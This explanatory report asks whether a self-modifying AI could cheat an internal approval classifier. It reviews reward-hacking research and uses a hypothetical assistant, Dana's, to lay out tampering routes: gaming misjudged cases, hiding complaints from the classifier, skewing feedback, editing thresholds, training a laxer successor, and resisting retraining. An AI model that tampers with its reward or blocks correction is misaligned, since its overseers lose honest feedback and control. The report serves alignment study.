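# Could a self-modifying AI cheat its own internal approval signal?

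## What is an internal approval signal, and why might an AI cheat it?

An internal approval signal is a reward that an AI system computes for itself and that is high when people approve of what the system does, or when the system expects that they would. The idea comes from human psychology, since most people care what their friends think of them even when nobody is watching. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, ask whether a machine with a similar drive would behave decently for similar reasons. But an AI may be able to modify itself in ways that people mostly cannot. If it can alter its own code or weights (the numbers that training sets), it could raise its approval score by rewriting the component that measures approval, without earning any approval.

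### Rewards, desires and classifiers

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent, which here means any program that chooses actions, by trial and error. A reward function turns what the agent did, perceived or thought into a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that whatever came before a high number becomes more likely. A program that learns Go this way might receive one point for each win and nothing else, and over many games it comes to play as though it wanted to win.

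An agent's learned desires are what training has made it pursue. They grow out of the reward function but can differ from what it measures. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Steven Byrnes (2025) imagines a programmer who presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. If the programmer presses it secretly, Byrnes expects the robot to end up wanting people to notice it following the rules, rather than caring about the rules themselves. If the programmer presses it in plain view, he expects the robot to want the button press itself and eventually to grab the button. The rewards could arrive on the same occasions in both cases. These are theoretical predictions, not lab results, but they show why the reward function alone is not enough to tell us what the agent will want.

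A classifier is a program, such as a spam filter, that sorts or scores its inputs. Engineers usually train classifiers on examples that people have labelled, so a classifier tends to do well on similar inputs and less well on unfamiliar ones. An approval classifier would take in an action, a plan or even a thought and estimate how much some person or group would approve of it. It is an internal classifier if it runs inside the agent, where the agent may be able to read or change it. An external judge is a person or separate system that scores the agent from outside.

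The phrase "approval reward" is already used in AI research to mean the verdict of an external judge. David Lindner used it that way in 2025 on AXRP, a podcast about risks from AI. In the training method he described, the agent receives two numbers at each step. One measures how well the task has turned out, and the other approximates how sensible humans think the action is in the long term. The outcome number is often zero partway through a task, so the overseers' verdict then guides the agent. The rest of this discussion concerns Byrnes's Approval Reward, with capitals, which is a different concept.

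Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to encourage. Its two forms are gaming and tampering. Gaming exploits the classifier's mistakes without changing it, as when a student discovers that the essay-marking software favours long essays and pads their essay. Tampering changes the classifier, its inputs, its training data or its output, as when the student gets hold of the teacher's password and edits the marks. The extreme form of tampering is wireheading, in which the agent sets its reward directly to a high value, so the reward no longer depends on what happens in the world.

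*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) gives a general reason to expect gaming. Almost no reward function for a complicated task captures exactly what its designers want, and training searches for high reward, so a stronger search finds more of the gaps. By this argument, reward hacking should grow as developers scale up RL. Tampering needs a separate argument because it depends on what the agent can reach. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out that standard RL algorithms assume a secure reward function and can perform poorly when the agent can interfere with the mechanism that produces its rewards. The two problems also need different remedies. Better marking software would catch the padded essay, but even flawless software wouldn't help if the student could edit the marks.

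### Approval Reward in people

Byrnes studies how to make AI safe if it comes to work like the human brain, and he thinks evolution gave people something very like an approval signal. In his account, the brain runs its own kind of reinforcement learning, with a reward function that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. The function has dozens of other entries, including Approval Reward, which fires most strongly when a person is with someone they like or admire, whom Byrnes calls Zoe, and the two are paying attention to each other. The person then feels good when Zoe seems to feel good and bad when she seems to feel bad. Over time these signals train the person to want Zoe to like them and what they are doing.

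The signal then spreads to similar situations, including ones where Zoe is absent and the person only imagines what she would think. The imagined version is weaker than the real one, but the person can produce it at any moment without effort. Byrnes guesses that it triggers thousands of times a day in most people.

Byrnes uses this signal to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame, chase status and take pride in following norms that nobody is there to enforce. He also uses it to explain some behavior that people usually credit to long-term planning. For example, he thinks someone saving up for a car is already being rewarded, in the form of pride, each time they tell a friend about the plan or imagine telling one. The usual description is that the saver accepts discomfort now in exchange for a reward in three months.

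Little of this is established yet. In a follow-up from March 2026, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes still describes Approval Reward as "a hypothesized component" of the brain's reward function, and the small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that he thinks produce it are hypothetical too. One reader of the 2025 post complained that a drive broad enough to explain saving for a car could explain nearly anything, and could not see what the hypothesis predicts that a rival account would not. That seems a fair complaint about the psychology. It weakens the engineering idea less, since a designer could copy the mechanism whether or not brains use it, but the designer could then no longer cite brains as evidence that it works.

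It is also unclear why evolution would make people want approval for its own sake, since a clever enough creature could work out that allies are useful and cultivate them on purpose. When a commenter raised this, Byrnes agreed that an ideal planner would do at least as well by acting as if it cared about approval only when this was useful. But humans are not ideal planners, and wanting a useful thing for its own sake makes up for not always thinking of it. He compares people who cannot feel pain, who are often careless about injuries even though they know what injuries lead to. He does not expect this reasoning to carry over to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can work out for itself how to do more or less anything people can. If he is right, an AGI would have no practical need for a real wish for approval, and it could produce the outward signs of one whenever they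 were useful.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

According to Byrnes, Approval Reward differs from nearly everything in the RL literature because it is not "behaviorist". A behaviorist reward function depends only on what the agent does and what results, as with points for winning at Go or a thumbs-up from a human rater. A non-behaviorist reward function also depends on what the agent is thinking. Textbook examples are rare, the main one being the curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for encountering things that its world model failed to predict.

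Byrnes cares about the distinction because a behaviorist reward function can penalise only the lies that somebody detects. An agent that has learned to lie without being detected gets the same reward as one that has stopped lying. He expects training on such rewards to make an agent want to avoid getting caught, at least if the agent is capable enough. A reward function with access to the agent's thoughts could in principle detect the intention to deceive before the agent acts.

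Byrnes uses a spider to explain how a reward function could respond to a thought. Genes can build a crude detector for a big spider in the visual field and wire it to an unpleasant signal, but they can't build one for the belief that a big spider is behind the sofa, because each brain learns its beliefs in a code that genes can't anticipate. If the unpleasant signal came only from the visual detector, the brain would soon learn to stop it by shutting the eyes. Byrnes proposes that a learned predictor sits in front of the reward signal. It picks up on what seeing a spider and suspecting a spider have in common, and it sets off the real signal in both cases. Approval would work the same way, with the predictor generalising from Zoe's actual smile to the thought of Zoe smiling. So a person can feel a sudden glow on realising that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment, although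 nothing outside their head has changed.

Byrnes calls such a reward function "itself a mind-reader", and much of his hope for it rests on that property. The same property also creates the possibility of cheating. Something has to interpret the agent's thoughts for the reward to depend on them. If that interpreter is a learned predictor, it will make mistakes that the agent could exploit. It also has to sit inside the agent, or at least be connected to it, which may put it within the agent's reach.

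### The question put to Byrnes

A commenter on Byrnes's December 2025 post *6 reasons* asked whether Approval Reward would be a safe source of motivation for an AGI. The comment distinguishes an internal module, which rewards people for doing what others would approve of even when nobody is there, from external approval by people who see what someone does. The commenter argued that both work in humans because both are hard for a human to cheat. People can't easily game the internal module because "we can't edit our minds". They can try to fool others, as fake billionaires do, but they are usually found out, and the disapproval that follows makes the pretence not worth it.

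An AGI might escape both limits. The commenter wondered whether it would modify itself to collect the reward or find ways to fool humans, and mentioned a well-known experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that human raters believed it had grasped the ball. In the terms above, the self-modifying AGI would be tampering with an internal classifier, while the robot hand was gaming an external judge. The commenter did not mention an intermediate case, in which an agent leaves its internal classifier alone but learns which thoughts and plans the classifier overrates. This would not require the ability to self-modify. More hopefully, the commenter also suggested that an approval drive might get an AI most of the way to alignment and prove robust enough.

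Byrnes, who has done the most to develop the idea, answered that he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward would not work on AGI, and that these overlapped with the commenter's. But he said he had no "airtight no-go theorem", did not know the answer and planned to think about it more. He added that he had not meant to present AGI with Approval Reward as a plan that would definitely solve alignment.

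The premise about people is also open to doubt, because another commenter in the same thread reported having gamed their own sense of approval by changing whose approval they imagined. For machines, *"Act-based approval-directed agents"* repeats an old argument that an agent whose aim is to maximise the output of a function will edit the function so that the output is high. The argument is sound for an agent with exactly that aim, but it gives much less reason to expect tampering from an agent whose learned desires concern something else, such as what people actually think of it. Most of the disagreement is about which of these agents training would produce.

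### Where an AI would get such a signal

All this assumes that the AI has an approval signal to cheat. Byrnes considers three ways future AGI might turn out, and his expectations differ sharply between them.

Byrnes says that large language models show some of the behaviour that goes with Approval Reward, a human drive, because they learn mostly by imitating human text. If AGI grows out of these models, it may inherit something like the drive. Optimists take this as grounds for hope, while pessimists reply that the behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models grow more powerful. Byrnes does not take a side, because he does not expect language models to reach general intelligence. He argues that an AI can get its abilities by imitating people, from rules that human designers write, or by searching for whatever achieves a goal. He thinks that imitation and hand-written rules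 cannot go far beyond what humans already know. Searching can, but it produces single-minded maximisers such as AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level.

Many people disagree. One commenter thought that if something replaces language models, it will probably be no more frightening than they are, because customers don't want to buy frightening systems. Byrnes replied that a dangerous system might be clever enough to behave well until it had an opportunity not to, that companies could make money from it in the meantime, and that researchers build impressive things even when there is no profit in them. His distinction between imitation and search has also become less clear, because developers now train language models with a good deal of reinforcement learning (RL) in addition to imitation. Byrnes says his argument about behaviorist rewards would apply to language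 models whose competence came overwhelmingly from RL. A language model that learned approval-seeking from human text may not have a separate approval classifier to tamper with.

Much theoretical work on alignment studies idealised utility maximisers, which assign a numerical value to each possible outcome and choose the action with the highest value on average. Byrnes thinks that, under the usual assumptions, Approval Reward cannot be added to such an agent in a way that reproduces the effects seen in people. The agent's preferences are about the state of the world, so it has a reason to want a desire only because having that desire helps bring about the thing desired. Human approval also applies to the desire itself, since people feel proud or ashamed of what they want.

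The remaining case is reinforcement-learning agents, the kind of AI that Byrnes expects to lead to AGI and to which the cheating question applies most directly. He says these agents will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function, and that nobody yet knows how to do that. The details of the human version remain unsettled, and an AI would not grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Competition might also keep developers from using a design that works. In a later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human like social drives* (2026), he describes the reward function as a slot in the source code that programmers can fill with whatever they like, and calls it by far the most important place to intervene. He writes that finding code that would produce good social motives is still "an unsolved problem".

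Even the question of whose approval should count is still open. One reader of the 2025 post noted that people don't care whether birds approve of their lunch, and asked whether an AGI might come to see humans the same way. Byrnes replied that the discussion needs a much more concrete design, listing the settings programmers could adjust and how each could fail, including when the agent modifies itself or builds a successor. In such a design, the approval classifier would be actual software, running on machines the agent might be able to reach.

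## In what ways could an AI raise its approval score without earning it?

An approval score is produced in several steps. Something happens in the world, the agent learns of it through cameras or messages, the agent forms beliefs about it, and the approval classifier turns those beliefs into a number. In a slower, parallel process, people give feedback that is used to retrain the classifier. An agent could raise its score at any of these steps, including feedback and retraining.

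*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists weak points where an agent might interfere with a reward model, which is a program that learns from a user's feedback how much reward to give. They are the feedback, the observations that the model uses, the code that implements it, and the machine register (a small slot of memory in the processor) that holds the result. An approval classifier has at least two more weak points: the agent's beliefs, which it may read as well as the observations, and whatever determines whose approval it predicts.

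### The reward function in use and the intended one

A useful notation comes from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They write the reward as R(S; Θ). S is the state of the world, and Θ (the Greek letter theta) stands for the parameters, the adjustable settings that determine how much reward each state earns. For an approval classifier, Θ would include its weights. The settings actually in use at time t are Θₜ, and the settings that the designers intended are Θ*. So there are two rewards to keep track of:

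- observed reward, which the agent receives: R(Sₜ; Θₜ)
- intended reward, which the designers care about: R(Sₜ; Θ*)

The reward function's settings, Θ, can change over time, and the agent's own actions can affect them. Designers want some of this flexibility so that a user can correct a faulty reward function while the agent is running. But it gives the agent two ways to increase its future reward. It can bring about a state that Θ rates highly, or it can change Θ to rate highly whatever state comes about. The user normally benefits only from changes to the state.

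In gaming, the settings in use already differ from the intended ones. Without changing Θ, the agent finds a state where the observed reward is high but the intended reward is low.

To define tampering, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the user expects the settings in use to eventually match the intended ones, provided that certain conditions hold. Typically, these conditions are that the agent leaves the source code alone and does not interfere with the feedback. An agent tampers with its reward function when it influences Θ by breaking one of these conditions.

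### Rocks and diamonds

Their running example is a gridworld, a toy environment made of square tiles. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them, and its intended task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. At each time step the agent receives

reward = Θ(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + Θ(rock) × rocks in the goal area.

The reward parameters are meant to be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but they start out reversed. If the agent visits the tile where a user stands, both parameters are set to their intended values. Two other tiles each represent one parameter, which flips between −1 and +1 whenever the agent steps on its tile. The designers require that the agent not bypass the user or step on the parameter tiles.

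Suppose the goal area holds one diamond and one rock. Under the starting settings, the two cancel out and the agent receives 0. After a visit to the user, the diamond is worth +1 and the rock −1, so they still cancel out. But if the agent skips the user and steps once on the diamond parameter's tile, both objects are worth +1 and it receives 2 at every time step, while the intended reward is still 0. According to Everitt and colleagues, an optimal standard RL agent sets both parameters to +1 and then collects everything.

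An agent could also tamper without changing any parameters. If a faulty reward function rewards it for collecting rocks, it could take a longer route around the user who would correct the function, and go on collecting them. An AI could likewise avoid an unfavourable update to its approval classifier without editing anything.

Whether the agent in the gridworld is tampering also depends on interpretation. If we described only the tiles, moves and points, we would just see an agent stepping on a useful tile. We call it tampering because the designers regard that tile as part of the reward function and expected the agent to keep off it. Everitt and colleagues note that the standard mathematical model of an RL problem does not contain enough information to tell whether tampering has occurred.

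### Fake diamonds and the delusion box

An agent can also leave the reward function alone and feed it false information, which Everitt and colleagues call input tampering. A real reward function receives an observation, such as a camera image, rather than the state of the world itself. Its designers have assumed that the image is a good guide to the facts that matter.

In their second gridworld, the agent and its reward function share a view of only four tiles, and the reward depends on the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens, which stays there wherever the agent goes. The agent scores highest by covering all four parts of the view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without having to move any real diamonds.

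Input tampering is harder to check for than changes to the reward function. Engineers can test a reward function on any string of bits, but they cannot do the same with the link between the world and those bits, because its input is a whole situation in the world. Input tampering is also harder to define. An agent that turns its head legitimately changes what its camera shows, while one that holds a photograph in front of the lens tampers with the input without altering the camera. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering by whether the observation still tracks the facts relevant to the task, within the range of variation the designers allowed. They also describe it as a special kind of gaming, since the reward function is unchanged but gives the wrong reward. This report counts it as tampering because the agent has interfered with the process that produces the reward.

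The idea is about a decade older than the gridworld. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) described a "delusion box", an imaginary device between an agent and its environment. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged, but each time the agent acts, it can also give the box a program to run on the observations. The reference entry *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already made a similar argument that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, would find ways to control its own reward channel.

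Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI too. Their reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to replace the reward with 1. They also worked out how sure the agent must be that the box exists before it will use it. Let p be the probability that the box exists, according to the agent, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. The expected reward from using the box is more than p, since the agent gets 1 whenever the box is real. The expected reward from not using it is less than p × r + (1 − p), even if the agent gets a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time p exceeds 1 / (2 − r). If it expects half the maximum reward from honest work, it will switch by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9,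 it may not switch until it is about 91 percent sure.

The paper also considers three other agents. A goal-seeking agent and one that tries to predict its observations would also use the box, because both can use it to produce the observations they want. Only a knowledge-seeking agent would avoid relying on the box, since faked observations teach it nothing about the world behind the box. These results concern idealised agents that by definition maximise a given quantity, and the paper presents them as informal arguments rather than theorems.

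Some agents lose accurate information when they cheat and others don't, a difference that matters for internal classifiers. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can cheat only by replacing their view of the world with fake data. The reinforcement-learning agent fakes only the reward and still receives accurate information about everything else. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about sensors. An agent that shares its observations with the reward function has some reason not to fake them, because it would lose information it may need. But if the reward function has its own separate feed, the agent can falsify that feed without affecting its own observations.

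### An assistant that wants a better score

A hypothetical assistant handles email, appointments and bills for a woman called Dana. An internal classifier examines each of the assistant's plans, along with the assistant's perceptions and beliefs, and estimates how much Dana would approve on a scale from 0 to 1. The assistant gets a reward if the score is at least 0.8. Every week Dana rates a sample of the assistant's actions, and her ratings retrain the classifier. The classifier also gives some weight to a few other people whose opinions Dana respects, including her accountant.

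The table lists the ways this assistant could raise its score, roughly in order from the world to the final number.

| Route | Kind of reward hacking | Does it need self-modification? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding cases that the classifier misjudges | Gaming | No |
| Distorting perceptions | Input tampering | No |
| Distorting beliefs | Input tampering | Only if the agent changes how it forms beliefs |
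| Corrupting the feedback | Tampering with the reward function | No |
| Changing whose approval counts | Gaming or tampering with the reward function | Only if the agent edits the classifier's settings |
| Editing the weights or threshold | Tampering with the reward function | Yes |
| Overwriting the output | Tampering with the reward function (wireheading) | Not strictly, but it needs access to the classifier's memory |
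| Building a successor with a laxer classifier | Tampering, carried out on another system | No |

**Misjudged cases.** Dana has always given good ratings to plans that saved her time, so the classifier has learned to give high scores to anything described as time-saving. The assistant cancels Dana's lunch with her sister and files the plan under "freeing up an afternoon". The classifier gives it 0.9, but Dana is furious when she finds out. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent looking for inputs that a reward model misjudges usually can't choose those inputs freely, because it has to bring about a real situation that produces them. This is less of an obstacle when the classifier reads plans, since an agent can produce a plan just by thinking of it.

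**Perceptions.** The classifier receives Dana's reactions through her inbox. The assistant creates a mail rule that moves her complaints to an archive folder, which the assistant can read but the classifier doesn't receive. This mail rule is a delusion box. Byrnes describes something similar in people in *Social drives 2* (2025). We may miss another person's disapproval because we aren't paying attention to them, or because we wrongly think they are reacting well. Since disapproval hurts, we have a motive to let this happen.

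**Beliefs.** Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world rather than directly on its observations. The mail rule would then gain the assistant nothing, because the assistant knows about the complaints in the archive folder. But the classifier would then depend on how accurate those beliefs are. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this but argues that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

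The classifier also has to interpret the beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of two predictive models that both assign 90 percent probability to state 1 and 10 percent to state 2. One stores this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function built for the first model would mistake the second model's probability for state 1 for its probability for state 2. Similarly, if Dana's assistant retrained its model of the world, the classifier might interpret the pattern that used to mean "Dana is annoyed" as "Dana is pleased". An agent could cause this deliberately by modifying itself, but further training could also cause it by accident. An easier method is to avoid evidence of failure. For example, if the assistant never checks whether the flowers it ordered for Dana's mother arrived, it can go on believing that they did.

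An AI could raise its score by manipulating the feedback that trains its approval classifier. The assistant chooses which of its actions Dana rates each week, so it sends her the ones that make it look good, and it sends them on Friday evenings, when she is in a good mood. After a few months the classifier gives higher scores, although the assistant never opened the file that holds the classifier's weights. More blatantly, the assistant could fill in the ratings itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum.

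An AI might also raise its score by changing whose approval counts. In Byrnes's account, Approval Reward depends on whether a person feels like a friend or an enemy and on how important they seem, so disapproval from an enemy or someone unimportant doesn't sting. He notes in *6 reasons* that Approval Reward itself can change whom someone admires. In *Social drives 2*, he suggests that an AI's designers could fix the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". Dana's assistant then couldn't reclassify her strict accountant as an enemy, but it might still come to treat him as unimportant.

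The assistant could raise its score by gaming the approval signal or by tampering with it. If the classifier weights people by how often Dana talks to them, booking fewer meetings with the accountant and more with an easily pleased colleague would be gaming, because the weighting rule stays the same. Deleting the accountant from the classifier's settings, or adding another AI system that approves of everything, would be tampering.

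An assistant with permission to edit its own files could lower its approval threshold from 0.8 to 0.3, and many mediocre plans would then receive rewards. At a threshold of 0, every plan receives a reward, whatever Dana would think of it, which is wireheading. An assistant can therefore reach wireheading through a series of small edits, each of which might look like a reasonable adjustment to a classifier that was too strict.

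The assistant could tamper with the output by writing a 1 over the reward in memory, without changing the classifier or the threshold. It may not need anyone's permission to do this. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in theory use it to set its own score. Leike and colleagues call existing examples like this "somewhat contrived" and say that the practical risk may depend on how carefully programmers follow good software design.

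**A successor.** Dana buys a second device and asks the assistant to set up a new assistant on it. The old assistant trains the new one's classifier only on ratings from a week when Dana was on holiday and liked everything. The old assistant hasn't changed its own code, so a lock on its own classifier would not have prevented this. In the part of their paper about modifiable agents, Ring and Orseau include in each action a description of the program that will run next, so changing oneself and choosing a successor are the same action in their formalism. But the laxer classifier raises the successor's score and not the old assistant's, so the old assistant would need some reason to care about another system's score.

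### When tampering looks like learning

An approval classifier has to change over time, because it will make mistakes at first and because Dana's job, friends and opinions will change. Freezing it on the first day would protect it from some kinds of tampering, but would also preserve its errors. So a change in Θ is not in itself a sign that anything has gone wrong.

In the gridworld we can easily tell which changes are improvements, because we know that the intended settings are +1 and −1. Dana can't write down her intended settings, and neither the designers nor the assistant can observe them, so everyone has to infer them from what she says and does. Everitt and colleagues explain that this inference is delicate because the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from its own data how Dana's feedback relates to what she wants. A designer has to specify that relationship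 in advance.

One common assumption is that people pursue the task more or less rationally, so they are more likely to approve better options. This assumption doesn't hold for feedback that the agent has already corrupted. With the wrong assumption, an assistant might treat ratings it had manipulated as good evidence, or dismiss a real correction from Dana as noise.

Two assistants could end up with identical classifiers, one through learning and the other through manipulation. Suppose both classifiers now give low scores to long reports. In the first case, Dana said she preferred short ones. In the second, the assistant sent long reports only on her busiest days, she rated them badly, and the assistant has had less to write since. Dana gave all the ratings herself, and the retraining was routine. Inspecting only the finished classifiers would reveal no difference, and even the training data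 might not reveal one without a record of how the assistant chose when to send the reports.

Trying to learn more doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents whose only reason to influence the user's feedback, under the paper's assumptions, is to make it more informative about what the user wants. They warn that such an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. This would improve its estimate of her preferences, but hardly anyone would want it to learn that way.

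The assistant can also change what Dana approves of, a difficulty that doesn't arise with diamonds. Everitt and colleagues mention Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional states to get more "likes". If that is true, and the algorithms' intended task is to provide useful content, they count it as tampering by systems already in use. Dana's assistant might spend weeks praising a risky investment until she is enthusiastic about it. The classifier would then correctly predict her approval, so no test of its accuracy would reveal that the assistant had changed her views.

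But good advice changes people's minds too. If the assistant shows Dana that the investment has high fees and she stops approving of it, her attitudes have changed through the same kind of process, and most people would be glad of it. The notation doesn't distinguish welcome changes like this from unwelcome ones. Dana's attitudes are part of the state of the world, S, so changing them can look like ordinary work, but they are also the standard for Θ*, so changing them changes the intended task. Everitt and colleagues set this complication aside by assuming that the intended task is fixed.

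One possible test is to ask what feedback Dana would have given if the assistant had followed a fixed, cautious policy. Everitt and colleagues use this test in one of their proposed designs. It would catch the weeks of flattery, since a cautious assistant wouldn't have praised the investment. But it might also discard the opinion Dana formed after reading about the fees, if a cautious assistant would have said nothing about them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent built this way may similarly ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the cautious policy. The designers would still have to decide which kinds of influence on Dana to allow, and that is much harder to write down than a rule about keeping off two tiles.

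## Would an AI want to change the classifier that rewards it?

An AI may know exactly how to tamper with its approval classifier and still not want to. Whether it wants to depends on how it compares possible futures. Suppose it can foresee one future in which it carries on working and another in which it rewrites the classifier and gets top scores for doing nothing. If it compares these futures by the scores it will receive in each, the second looks better. If it judges both with the classifier it has now, the second looks worse because the work doesn't get done.

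### Ten steps of work

Suppose Dana's assistant is planning its next ten steps. For simplicity, its reward at each step is the classifier's score, with no threshold, and honest work scores 0.7. Editing the classifier takes one step, which scores 0. After that, the edited classifier gives everything a score of 1, so the assistant stops paying Dana's bills and does work that the original classifier would score 0.

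| How the assistant adds up the scores | Honest work | Tampering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By whichever classifier is in use at each step | 10 × 0.7 = 7 | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 |
| By the present classifier throughout | 10 × 0.7 = 7 | 0 + 9 × 0 = 0 |

The assistant predicts the same events in both rows, and only the classifier that scores them changes. The difference therefore doesn't come from intelligence or foresight.

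The result in the first row depends on the numbers. With n steps to go, tampering scores n − 1 and honest work scores 0.7n, so tampering scores higher once the assistant plans at least four steps ahead. If honest work scored 0.95 per step, tampering would score higher only beyond 20 steps, and over ten steps the assistant would leave the classifier alone (9.5 against 9). A short planning horizon or a classifier that scores honest work highly therefore reduces the incentive to tamper. In the second row, tampering isn't worthwhile at any horizon. Even if the assistant went on working honestly after the edit, the original classifier would give it only 6.3 over ten steps instead of 7, because the edit used up a step.

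### Three kinds of agent

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned this contrast into a general theory. Its agents can rewrite any part of themselves at any step, including their utility function, the rule an agent uses to score how well things are going. The utility function corresponds to the classifier in the example.

The assistant in the first row of the table is a hedonistic agent, which scores each future step by whatever rule will be in force by then. In the paper's example, a generally intelligent program plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move, and the command sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can never do better than to make this change. Afterwards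 it only has to stop anyone from changing the function back. In the worst case it becomes what they call a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep running and which could be hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being switched off, and the paper doesn't work out which conditions lead to which outcome.

An ignorant agent scores the future by its present rule but doesn't foresee that modifying itself will change how it behaves. In the ten-step example, it would expect to lose one step to the edit and then go on working honestly, for a total of 6.3, so it would decline. But in the paper's model an agent loses nothing by modifying itself, so the ignorant agent is indifferent to doing so. It isn't trying to cheat, but it could easily damage itself by accident. Dana's assistant might delete the classifier's files to free up disk space without realising that this would change its own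 behaviour.

A realistic agent, such as the assistant in the second row, uses its present rule and correctly predicts what a modified version of itself would do. It may still rewrite itself, perhaps to run faster, but Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts out choosing optimally, every later version will choose optimally by the original rule. Bill Hibbard had already proved something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only when it sees a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues' 2016 result doesn't need that restriction, so it also covers an agent that settles ties at random.

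The theorem assumes, however, that the agent knows what each modification would do and reasons perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the result fails for agents with imperfect rationality. This could happen if an agent mistakes a harmful edit for a harmless one. It would then judge its next edit by the altered rule, which may allow a further change in the same direction.

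The theorem also protects only the rule, not the information that goes into it. In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues point out that their chess program could still tamper with the chessboard software to make it report wins. Faked wins would satisfy the program's original rule, which is to maximise the reward that arrives. By contrast, the assistant in the second row refuses to tamper because its present standard is the classifier's rating of its work. If its standard were instead the number that arrives in its reward register, tampering would score higher, 9 to 7, by its present standard too.

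### Using the present classifier to plan

If judging by the present classifier removes the motive to edit it, designers could build agents that always judge that way. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this while designing the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues call the principle current reward function optimization. In their notation, an agent making a choice at time k stops maximising the sum of

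R(Sₜ; Θₜ), the reward by the settings in use at each future time t,

and maximises the sum of

R(Sₜ; Θₖ), the reward by the settings in use now.

In practice, the agent would simulate where a plan leads and use its current classifier to score every simulated state, including any that come after an edit to the classifier, so it would gain nothing from the edit.

But this also gives the agent a reason to resist legitimate corrections. If Dana's assistant foresees that next month's retraining will make it behave in ways that today's classifier scores badly, it will want to prevent the retraining. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Similarly, a realistic agent whose utility function is supposed to improve as it learns may modify itself to stop learning.

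Everitt and colleagues describe a version designed to avoid this. The agent plans on the false assumption that its present reward function will determine all its later actions, so it sees no benefit in protecting or changing that function. In the gridworld, it neither dodges the user nor steps on the parameter tiles, and it gathers diamonds as the designers intended. But it also won't protect the reward function from accidents, so designers would have to decide whether they care more about that protection or about the user's ability to make corrections.

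Both versions make two assumptions that an approval classifier might break. The first is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This would be false if other people's AI systems could inspect the assistant's classifier and cooperated only with assistants whose classifiers were strict about honesty. The assistant would then have a reason to edit its classifier that has nothing to do with its score. The second is that the reward function scores only states of the world and not its own settings. An approval classifier might well score the edit itself, based on whether Dana would approve of it.

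### The argument that advanced agents will intervene

So far the designers have chosen the agent's standard, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an advanced agent that has to learn its goal from its rewards. They argue that it will face an ambiguity that the data can't resolve in the designers' favour.

Dana's assistant has received thousands of rewards for work that she approved of. The rewards could be for pleasing Dana or for making the classifier output a high number. Both hypotheses fit everything the assistant has seen, because the classifier produced a high number whenever the assistant pleased her. An agent that wants to know which is right can change the classifier's output and see whether a reward follows. It will, since the reward is whatever the classifier outputs. This result counts against the hypothesis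 about Dana, but no result could have counted against the hypothesis about the number.

The ten-step example shows roughly how confident the assistant must be for the test to be worth running. Suppose it assigns probability q to the hypothesis about the number. The test uses up one step. If the hypothesis is right, the assistant gets 9 over the remaining steps. If it is wrong, the assistant returns to honest work and gets 6.3. It would get 7 by never testing, so the test is worth running when q is above about 26 percent. If the assistant is planning a thousand steps ahead, about 0.2 percent is enough. So an agent with long-term plans would find the test attractive even if it thought the designers' reading far more likely.

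Cohen and colleagues' conclusion depends on a number of assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about its situation.
- It plans sensibly under uncertainty, which includes running an experiment when the answer is worth the cost.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers had in mind.
- The experiment is cheap.
- The agent has a wide enough range of actions that some way of taking over the reward exists.
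- It can outplay the people who would try to stop it.

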